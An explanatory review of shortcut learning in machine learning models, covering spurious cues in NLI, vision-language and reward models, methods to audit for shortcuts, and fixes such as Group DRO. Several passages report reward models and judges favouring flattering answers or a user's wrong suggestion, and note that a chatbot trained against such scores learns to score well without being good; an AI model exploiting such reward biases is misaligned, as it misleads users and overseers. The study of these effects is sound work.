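*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested separately whether MNLI, a large inference dataset, contains such cues and whether models use them. A sentence pair containing "never" has 2.86 times the odds of being a contradiction as a pair without it. If a third of the pairs without the word are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. To test whether models use the cues, the researchers had GPT-4o remove each one with a small edit that left the relation between the sentences unchanged, and another language model checked the edits. They counted a cue as used if removing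 it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by enough.

BERT, from 2018, used nine of the ten cues tested. RoBERTa, a 2019 model with much the same design, used six and ignored the cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. When the same procedure was applied to classifying reviews as positive or negative, it found cues in the data, but the models used none of them. So even small models of the same generation did not always use the cues in their training data as shortcuts. These results can't be assumed to apply to current language models, which are far larger.

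### Objects that a model expects to see

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, recognise an object partly by the things that usually surround it. Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in streets but 83% of the time in unusual places, such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, it also reported one seven times as often when the picture showed a street scene as when the picture was chosen at random.

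The researchers had GPT-4 list up to 32 cues for each object, meaning things that often appear near it. After filtering the list, they used an object detector to rank pictures by how clearly each cue was present. They took the 50 or 100 pictures at each end of the ranking and asked the model, in three wordings, whether it saw the object. They did this for pictures with and without the object. For each object they kept the cue with the largest effect, then averaged these effects across objects.

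The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the cue and without it. ImageNet here means a subset of 100 classes, and COCO is a collection of photos of everyday scenes.

| Model | Released | Object present, ImageNet | Object present, COCO | Object absent, ImageNet | Object absent, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 2024 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 95.6 / 79.6 | 18.4 / 1.0 | 21.8 / 2.7 |
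| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 2024 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 95.3 / 80.1 | 12.1 / 0.5 | 13.5 / 1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 88.0 / 67.6 | 5.2 / 0.2 | 11.2 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 2024 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 95.0 / 80.0 | 9.0 / 0.5 | 18.1 / 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | February 2026 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 96.9 / 86.4 | 18.8 / 1.9 | 6.8 / 0.3 |

Every model did worse without the cue, but none came close to depending on it completely. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini on COCO, the model still recognised two thirds of the objects.

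These are the gaps for the most damaging cue that the researchers found for each object, so a typical cue matters less. Choosing the largest gap also tends to exaggerate the effect, because gaps vary by chance. If a model recognises an object in 90% of pictures and no cue has any effect, the gap between two random groups of 50 pictures has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the largest of ten independent gaps would average about 9 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found that chance doesn't explain them, but the recognition gaps are probably still somewhat too large. The results for absent objects are harder to explain by chance. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the same calculation gives about 4 points, while the gaps on ImageNet ranged from 5 to 17 points.

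Ravuru and Srivastava also object that SpurLens measures only a correlation, because it compares pictures that happen to contain the cue with pictures that don't. A hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or half hidden. Hosseini and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They deleted the parts of each picture that showed the object and asked again whether it was there. On HardImageNet, a dataset of objects with strong cues, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50% of the pictures with the strongest cues and 37% of those with the weakest. The 37% may be so high because the deleted patches leave a hole in the object's shape. Both groups had such holes, so the difference between the two figures is more informative. Qwen2-VL also reported objects in 7% of its answers about completely black pictures, which no visual cue can explain.

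At least part of the problem arises before the language model is involved. Simple classifiers trained on the output of the vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers, had gaps of about 6 points, similar to those of Qwen2-VL. This may be why instructions helped little. Telling LLaVA to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised its false reports in pictures with the cue from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking Qwen2-VL to describe the picture first cut its false reports from 9.5% to 4.0%, but also lowered the share of real objects it recognised without their cue from 92% to 82%.

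### Sentence pattern instead of meaning

A language model could learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a certain kind of answer and ignore the words in the question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning. However, a model that does use the words might also answer "France", since that is a sensible guess at what someone asking a garbled question about Paris wants to know.

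In a controlled experiment, the researchers created the correlation themselves by giving each kind of fact from Wikipedia, such as a person's occupation or a book's genre, its own sentence pattern. They then trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models from 2024, on 21,606 examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a fact appeared in its own pattern and when it appeared in another kind's pattern.

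| OLMo-2 Instruct | Training wording | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93 / 42 | 91 / 40 | 90 / 41 | 24 / 25 | 53 / 44 |
| 7 billion | 92 / 51 | 91 / 43 | 90 / 49 | 22 / 27 | 75 / 63 |
| 13 billion | 94 / 40 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 56 | 13 / 24 | 84 / 50 |

The models answered as if antonyms made no difference, and their scores fell by about half when the pattern changed. However, Shaib and colleagues had deliberately made the sentences neutral. A fact about a country read something like "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". Apart from X itself, only the pattern indicated whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so a model that used it was using the best information available. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to associate a pattern with a kind of answer, but not that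 models learn to do this when the meaning of the sentence would indicate the kind of answer equally well.

The researchers studied correlations that nobody had planted using FlanV2, a collection of training tasks built from fixed templates. They counted a template as familiar for a given example if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

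This way of sorting the templates produces a gap almost by itself, because any model whose answers vary with the wording, for whatever reason, will do better on near-copies of prompts it got right than on near-copies of prompts it got wrong. The scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick on this task all match fractions of 6 to 16 cases, so the samples may also have been very small. OLMo-2-7B, the only one of the four models known to have trained on these data, scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words even in familiar templates. Under the researchers' criteria, low scores in these conditions suggest that a model relies on particular words rather than on sentence pattern.

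Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, showed almost no gap on a second task, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorised the answers. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

### Reward models that prefer a style

When companies train a chatbot on human preferences, they often train a second model first, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 is

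1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If a bulleted list raises a reward model's score by 1, the model predicts that people will choose the list over an equally good answer in prose 73% of the time. A chatbot trained on these scores will learn to write lists, whether or not people want them.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, then compared models' preferences with people's on 100 pairs of answers per feature, with three human votes on each pair. The models were four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three general language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), all from 2024 or 2025.

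Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. The language models used as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time.

The models' strongest preference was for answers with a list, which they chose 89.5% of the time. This preference was also the least likely to be spurious, because people chose these answers about as often. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, yet when the researchers isolated jargon, the reward models favoured it far more than people did.

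Reward models can be biased towards long answers or short ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa, and four from 2025. The test used school maths problems, for which a right answer can be short or long. The short right answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184, and the padded right ones 477. The DeBERTa model couldn't tell right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but it favoured right answers once they were padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

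The five models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when a right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein and colleagues then took questions that each model could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best model scored the wrong answer higher 24% of the time, and the DeBERTa model 63%. All five gave higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. This effect was weak on average, with rank correlations of about 0.1, but the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

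It is debatable how far length is a spurious feature. A thorough answer is usually longer than a vague one, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two ways of removing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Length that comes from padding is spurious, but a reward model that ignored length altogether would lose useful information.

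### Does size or broad pretraining help?

Larger or more broadly pretrained models do better on some of these tests. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models that shared a training procedure and came from the same family of language models. The one with 0.6 billion parameters sided with a mistaken user 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the one with 8 billion. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text than BERT, used fewer word cues. Hosseini and colleagues left out Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on land and water, because it no longer challenges multimodal models used without further training.

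A multimodal model that never trained on the Waterbirds pictures had no chance to learn their link between bird and background, so its success on them doesn't show that it would resist that shortcut if it did train on them. Pretrained models do pick up new shortcuts when the fine-tuning data contain them. The networks that learned to rely on a single pixel had trained on ImageNet first, and OLMo-2 learned to rely on sentence patterns during fine-tuning, after pretraining on 3 trillion words or word fragments.

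Larger OLMo-2 models did not handle changed patterns better either. With synonyms, the smallest model lost 51 points, the middle one 48 and the largest 51. The larger models were better only at handling paraphrases, and mostly when the paraphrases stayed within the same kind of fact.

Newer models aren't consistently better. Compared with Qwen2-VL, Qwen3.5 had smaller gaps on COCO but larger ones on ImageNet, both in recognising objects and in reporting absent ones. Hosseini and colleagues caution against using their figures to rank models, so the comparison suggests at most that two years of progress did not remove the problem in small open models. The table includes no large model from 2026, and no reward model or judge from that year. Pretraining probably protects a model best against cues that are rare or contradictory in its training set, and least against cues that hold nearly everywhere,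 such as roads around fire hydrants.

### Tests that keep only the hard cases

Some benchmarks measure reliance on a cue by including only examples in which following the cue fails. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. It keeps only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. The hard setting of RM-Bench, an older benchmark for reward models, uses only pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance in this setting.

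The near-chance accuracy applies only to pairs in which style and quality conflict. Imagine a reward model that is right on 95% of pairs in which style and quality agree and 50% of pairs in which they conflict. If a tenth of real pairs are conflicts, it is right 90.5% of the time overall. Its accuracy on the hard benchmark would be 50%, which is its worst-group accuracy. That number helps us find out whether the model uses style and predict what happens when a chatbot trains against it, because training will push the chatbot toward answers that score well without being good. It is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong on ordinary pairs.

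Tests of texture against shape have a related weakness. They use artificial pictures that combine, for example, the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and in some of them the texture also fills the background. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which networks increasingly classified by shape as the background texture gradually faded. Part of the apparent preference for texture therefore came from the amount of texture in the test pictures.

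### How common are shortcuts?

Reviews of the subject list dozens of cases. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* has examples from medicine, vision, language, cybersecurity and finance, and concludes that the problem is fundamental to how people train and evaluate AI systems. These examples show that shortcuts can occur in almost any field, but not how often they do. Published cases could overstate the frequency, because people rarely write papers about models they checked and found sound. They could also understate it, because people mainly find the cues they think to look for, and many models in use have never been checked for shortcuts.

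A few studies report how many cases they checked, including those where they found nothing. One of the four COVID-19 datasets had cues in sharpness or contrast. Ravuru and Srivastava found nine shortcuts among ten candidates in BERT on one task and none on another. Hosseini and colleagues describe an earlier search of ImageNet that found no spurious cue for nearly two thirds of the classes. That search relied on people to identify the cues and could detect only a few per class, whereas SpurLens tried up to 32 candidates per object and kept the strongest.

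The answer depends heavily on what counts as a shortcut. Nearly every model in these tests has one if any measurable dependence on a spurious feature is enough. Under a stricter definition, where the shortcut must replace the intended concept almost entirely, as the single pixel did, none of the multimodal models has one. The clearest natural example is then the old DeBERTa reward model, which couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones without using length. To estimate how common shortcuts are, someone would have to draw models at random from those in use, and decide which cues to test and what size of effect counts before testing any of them.

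## How can one find out whether a trained model uses a shortcut?

Anyone who suspects that a model relies on a particular feature can change that feature in a set of inputs, leave everything else alone, and count how often the model's answer changes. This test takes little effort and is fairly conclusive. Without a particular feature in mind, one first has to find candidates, and the methods for doing that are much less reliable.

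### Testing a known suspect

Take 300 new photographs with red corners, half of them of cats and half of dogs. Run the network on them, recolour the corner pixel blue, and run it again. The three rules from the cat-and-dog example give different results:

| What the network learned | 150 cats | 150 dogs |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat or dog" | no answers change | no answers change |
| "Cat XOR pixel colour" | all change from "cat" to "dog" | all change from "dog" to "cat" |
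| Colour alone | all change from "cat" to "dog" | all change from "cat" to "dog" |

Every answer changes under both of the last two rules, but the direction of the changes shows which one the model uses. The test works even if the corner was red in every training picture, because the auditor makes the blue-cornered pictures that the data lack.

A real network will usually fall in between. Let p be the flip rate, the share of all pictures from this source for which recolouring the pixel would change the answer. The chance of seeing no changes in n pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5% when p = 0.99%, so if no answer changes, one can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pictures. If 12 of the 300 answers change, the estimated flip rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2%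 to 7%.

Counting changed answers can miss a weak dependence on the pixel, because the animal may outweigh it in nearly every picture. Recording the predicted probabilities as well helps detect such a dependence. Suppose recolouring the pixel lowers the probability of "cat" by 2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across 300 pictures. The standard error is 10/√300 ≈ 0.58 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points and excludes zero, even if no answer changed. Recolouring a different pixel serves as a control. If that has the same effect, the network is sensitive to small changes in general rather than to the corner pixel in particular.

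Recolouring the corners compares each picture with itself, which holds everything else fixed. Comparing pictures that happen to have blue corners with pictures that happen to have red ones would be weaker evidence, because the two sets may differ in other ways, as with the fire hydrants in streets and warehouses. A correlation in the training data is weaker still, because it describes the data and not the model. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten word cues on BERT and RoBERTa, and the cue with the strongest link to its label was the only one they could not confirm in either model.

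### Why a heat map is weaker evidence

A heat map colours each pixel by its contribution to the model's answer for one picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a common way to compute one, starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Each neuron's share of the score is called its relevance. If a neuron's value of 3 came from inputs that contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive two thirds and one third of its relevance. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

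A heat map can miss an input that the network depends on. In the simplest version of LRP, an input of 0 receives no relevance because it contributes nothing to the score. Suppose a network reverses every answer when the blue value of a picture's corner rises to 1. A pure red corner has a blue value of 0, so the heat map gives that input zero relevance, although raising it to 1 would always flip the answer. The recolouring test can reveal this dependence because it measures the score of a changed picture, while the heat map only divides up the score of the original.

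Other methods have a related problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear, including the popular Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The researchers prove that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, and they apply this result to identifying spurious features. For example, if a model has only one feature, completeness fixes that feature's score at the output minus the baseline, whatever the output would do if the feature changed slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues add that once the question is precise,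 running the model many times can work better.

These are worst cases, but explanations also performed poorly in experiments with planted cues. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on a planted cue, then tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps and similar attributions, measures of sensitivity to a named concept, and rankings of the most influential training examples. None was effective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues, but notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanations.

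### Clustering the heat maps

Heat maps can still suggest candidates, provided that someone confirms them by intervention. Looking at them one at a time is slow, and many pictures will not contain the cue at all. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore sort the maps into clusters, on the theory that pictures with similar maps get their label for similar reasons. They call the method spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

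1. Compute a heat map for every picture in a class, and shrink the maps to a coarser grid.
2. Measure the similarity of two maps as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how fast similarity fades. Keep only the links between near neighbours.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and the sums of its rows in a diagonal matrix D, and compute L = I − D⁻¹S. If the maps form separate groups with no links between them, L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group. In practice, a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a large gap suggest that many groups.
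4. Use the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the pictures. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) projects these coordinates onto a plane, where a person can see the clusters and inspect the pictures in each.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. Besides the copyright tag on the horse pictures, they found a shortcut they had missed when inspecting heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Their neural network accepted only square pictures, so software had padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly a uniform blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes.

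They then checked both findings by editing images. Cutting out the tag weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output for aeroplanes. However, nobody can count the shortcuts this experiment missed, because there is no full list of the ones these models learned.

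Delzer and Bender tested the method on nine datasets for which they knew the cue. Eight had 1,000 pictures each, with one or two minority groups of ten pictures, and the ninth was a somewhat larger set of microscope images. They tried to use the clusters to work out which pictures had the cue, and got usable labels for five of the nine datasets.

The labels were nearly perfect when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. They were much worse when the cue was a watermark on photos of faces, where a bold watermark usually meant a smile. The data contained 10 unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. The researchers marked 30 unsmiling faces as having one, but only 6 of them did. When the cue was the person's gender and the task was to recognise blond hair, the researchers got no usable labels.

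Delzer and Bender's test was harder than noticing that a shortcut exists, since a rough cluster with a few clear examples may be enough to raise suspicion. But it was easier than a real audit in another respect, because they knew what they were looking for and tuned the settings extensively. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced some of the results. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they outlined the clusters by hand.

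Some of the clusters that missed the known shortcut may have revealed a different one. In one set of tissue images, the clusters separated images with a black bar across them from those without, instead of separating images by hospital. All the images with the bar belonged to one class, so the network could have been using the bar as well. Delzer and Bender had no reliable labels for such cues and did not pursue them.

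### Writing candidates as rules

In text, a program can check directly whether a cue is present. In UNMASK, the procedure Ravuru and Srivastava used, GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. From 5,000 examples in MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty rules were removed.

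The researchers then ran every rule on the examples and tested whether it matched examples with a particular label more often than chance would explain, correcting for the number of tests. They repeated the test on held-out examples and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. These included well-known cues such as negation and shared words, though nobody had listed them in advance.

The causal check is a version of the recolouring test in which GPT-4o edits each pattern out of the sentence pairs. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model judges the edited pair without seeing the original label, to check that the label still holds. A paired t-test then compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the edit. A pattern counts as a shortcut if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and significant at the 1% level. For the nine patterns confirmed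 in BERT, the average drop ranged from 7 to 15 points. One run cost about $10 in language model fees.

The pattern that failed the test in both models paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Its estimated effect was 7.4 points, larger than that of two patterns the researchers confirmed. But they had only 27 usable pairs for it, and they calculate that a test of that size would detect an effect that large about a third of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models ignore the pattern.

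An edit can also change more than the pattern. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Of the 50 edits to sentence pairs, 45 kept it, and the other five softened the meaning, for instance from "never" to "rarely". If a classifier with no shortcut lowered its probability by 50 points on a tenth of the pairs, the average drop would be 5 points, which is not far below some of the measured effects. RoBERTa received the same edits and showed almost no effect for three patterns on which BERT dropped by 7 to 10 points, so a change of meaning can't explain BERT's results for those three. It may explain part of the effect for the six patterns that both models used.

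Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on CivilComments, a dataset of about 269,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. In this dataset, comments that mention certain groups of people are more often toxic. People had already labelled eight such groups. UNMASK's patterns recovered six of them and missed "male" and "female". A simpler search for the ten single words most strongly linked to toxicity returned only insults and none of the eight groups.

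The procedure can only find cues that fit a short true-or-false rule, so it misses cues such as topic or writing style. An edit that removes one pattern also removes the patterns that occur with it, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each one contributes.

### Naming cues in sound recordings

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe in words the parts of a recording that most affect a classifier's output. They cut the recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence different pieces, and record how the output changes. A second model uses these changes to estimate which pieces matter most. They keep the top 10% and have six audio-language models describe what those pieces contain. Another language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into a few concepts that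 set the class apart, and they keep a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models agree on it. A person then looks for concepts that do not belong to the class.

One study tested for shortcuts using five sounds from AudioSet Strong, a collection with precise labels for when each sound occurs. For each sound, it trained one classifier on recordings that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with applause, and another on recordings without the second sound. To see whether the first classifier had learned a shortcut, the study compared its performance on test recordings with and without the second sound. The recall in the table is the average of two shares: the target recordings the classifier recognised and the other recordings it correctly rejected.

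| Target and second sound | Recall with second sound | Recall without it | Matching concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | only "continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | none |

The drop was significant for the first four classifiers, so those four had learned a shortcut. The method clearly picked out three of the four shortcuts. Its description of the other, "continuous sound", was less clear but might still lead a careful auditor to identify the wind.

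Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for the six classifiers without a planted shortcut (the five trained on clean recordings and the one for dogs and clocks). No false alarms in six cases means only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 39%, by the same formula as for the pixel. Three hits out of four give a 95% interval of 19% to 99% for the hit rate.

Their scoring was also lenient. Besides "applause", the clean applause classifier produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", none of which counted as a false alarm. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate all three. Half of the applause recordings that the researchers explained had labels for music, which they say can sound like a beep when cut off abruptly, so the editing probably caused the "beep".

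The test sets with and without the second sound use different target recordings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that sound. The clean bird classifier, which was trained without wind, also did better on the recordings with wind (0.85 against 0.76), so about half of the drop for birds may be due to harder recordings in the set without wind. Testing the same bird recordings with and without added wind would have settled this.

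### A constant pixel leaves no trace

None of these methods would suggest, as a possible shortcut, a corner pixel that was red in every training picture. In the heat maps, the pixel would have either no relevance or much the same role in every picture, so no cluster would form around it. UNMASK would discard a rule that is true of every example, because such a rule can't be associated with one label more than another. The audio method drops any concept that isn't specific to one class.

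One can also search for the smallest realistic change to a picture that flips the model's answer, which *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes as a way to detect shortcuts. If the answer changes from "cat" to "dog" while the picture still looks like a cat, that suggests the model uses a shortcut. But the changes usually come from an image generator, and Delzer and Bender trained theirs on the same pictures as the classifier. Such a generator is unlikely to produce features missing from those pictures, such as a blue corner if it has only been trained on red ones.

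The remaining option is to change the inputs one by one, without a particular shortcut in mind. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 values. The table shows how long a machine that classifies 10,000 photographs a second would take to test one change to each value, or each combination of values, on 300 photographs.

| Values changed together | Number of combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
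| One | 150,528 | 75 minutes |
| Two | 11.3 billion | 11 years |
| Three | 570 trillion | 540,000 years |

Testing single values is therefore practical, but 300 photographs are too few for so many tests. An input with a flip rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of producing no flips in 300 photographs, so some such inputs would pass. To be 95% confident that no input with a flip rate of 1% or more has passed, one needs to test each input on about 1,500 photographs.

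A network can pass every test that changes a single pixel and still depend on a pair of pixels. Suppose it reverses its answer only when two particular pixels are both blue, and both are red in the test photographs. Changing either one alone then has no effect. Changing thousands of pixels at once covers many pairs, but the picture soon stops looking like a photograph, and the answer may change only because the animal has become hard to recognise.

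### What a clean audit establishes

If none of 300 answers changes when the corner turns blue, the flip rate is probably below 1% for that pixel, that change of colour, that source of pictures and that trained network. The same design trained with another random seed needs its own test. The 1% limit applies to the average flip rate over all pictures. If black cats at night make up 0.1% of them, the network could get every such picture wrong when the corner is blue and still have about a 74% chance of passing. Testing each group separately avoids this, provided the auditor knows which groups to separate.

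A search that finds no candidates is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because it may have missed them. When Ravuru and Srivastava looked for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidates survived in one of its six parts. They say they can't tell whether that part has no surface cues or only cues their rules can't express.

The more often a method catches existing shortcuts, the more reassuring it is when it finds none. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model uses a shortcut, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method catches three in four shortcuts, finding none lowers the probability to 20%. If it catches one in five, the probability only falls to 44%. Methods that search for candidate shortcuts catch almost no dependences on things that never varied in the training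 data, so the probability of such a dependence stays at about 50%.

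## Which changes to data or training remove a shortcut, and what must one know to use them?

Removing a shortcut requires information that the training labels do not provide. Randomising the spurious feature works well, but one must know which feature it is. Other methods need a group label for every picture, data from several sources, or a few labels for new pictures. Some methods need even less, but they rely on assumptions about how networks learn, and their gains are less dependable.

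### Randomising a known feature

If engineers suspect that a network uses the corner pixel as a shortcut, a program can recolour the pixel red or blue at random each time the network trains on a picture. The pixel's colour then doesn't predict the label, whether it was originally constant, a perfect cue or a 95% cue. The rule "cat XOR pixel colour" also stops fitting the training data, because it is wrong whenever the corner turns blue. Engineers don't have to collect new pictures or sort the old ones into groups. Painting every corner red also removes the shortcut, as long as the program does the same to every picture the network later classifies.

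Backgrounds are harder to change than pixels, but changing them can greatly improve accuracy. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, made three versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water. The clean version had random backgrounds, while in the two skewed versions the background matched the bird in about 97% and 99.6% of the pictures. They fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained networks on each version. The table gives the error rates on test pictures with random backgrounds.

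| Network | Random backgrounds in training | 97% match | 99.6% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer | 2.0% | 9.4% | 19.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 10.7% | 25.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 3.7% | 10.9% |

Random backgrounds prevented at least three quarters of the errors that occurred with the 97% match. This was an easy case because someone had already cut out the birds. In ordinary photographs, cutting out the object can leave marks that become a new cue.

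### What one counterexample can do

If engineers can't edit the feature, they can collect pictures that break the correlation. Suppose every training picture had a red corner, and they add one photograph of a cat with a blue corner, correctly labelled "cat". The XOR rule, which gives the right animal when the corner is red and the wrong one when it is blue, labels this picture "dog", so it no longer fits the data.

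Excluding every wrong rule takes more than one picture. In the example with snout, ears and pixel, sixteen rules fitted the red-cornered pictures. One blue-cornered picture eliminates eight of them, and it takes all four kinds of blue-cornered picture to leave only the intended concept. Similarly, if every dog in the training data had a blue corner and every cat a red one, a blue-cornered cat rules out colour alone, but it takes a red-cornered dog to rule out "dog only if the animal is a dog and the corner is blue".

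A large network can also keep the wrong rule and memorise the counterexamples. In an extreme case, Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 to tell whether a small square on a plain background was bright or dark. The brightness of the background predicted the answer in 98% of the 800 training pictures. The network classified all 800 correctly, including the 16 exceptions, but its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 1.8%.

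Giving the exceptions more weight helps little once the network has memorised them. If the network gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1% for a memorised exception, counting that exception 49 times raises its influence on the network's parameters from 0.001 to only about 0.05, compared with 0.5 for any picture at the start of training.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that discarding majority pictures worked better in large models than giving the minority more weight. This may be because, as they propose, networks prefer to memorise as few pictures as possible. If all four groups are the same size, a network that follows the cue has to memorise half of the pictures. But balancing Waterbirds this way would leave only 224 of its 4,795 training pictures, because the smallest group has 56.

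### When every picture has a group label

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error. It chooses the function h with the smallest value of

max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(h(picture i), label i),

where the sum runs over the n_g training pictures in group g. Suppose one rule recognises animals but errs on 8% of every group, while another uses only the 95% cue. Ordinary training prefers the colour rule, because its average error is 5%. Group DRO prefers the animal rule, because the colour rule is wrong on every minority picture.

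The algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with a high loss. Because models usually generalise worse on small groups, it can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the user chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for a group of 56 pictures and 0.02 for a group of 3,500.

Group DRO also fails when the network memorises the training pictures, because the loss is then almost zero in every group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues therefore combined it with strong weight decay or early stopping. With ordinary settings, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. With strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy reached 84.6% and average accuracy was 96.6%. The same weight decay without Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, presumably because the network could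 no longer memorise the exceptions and still relied on the background.

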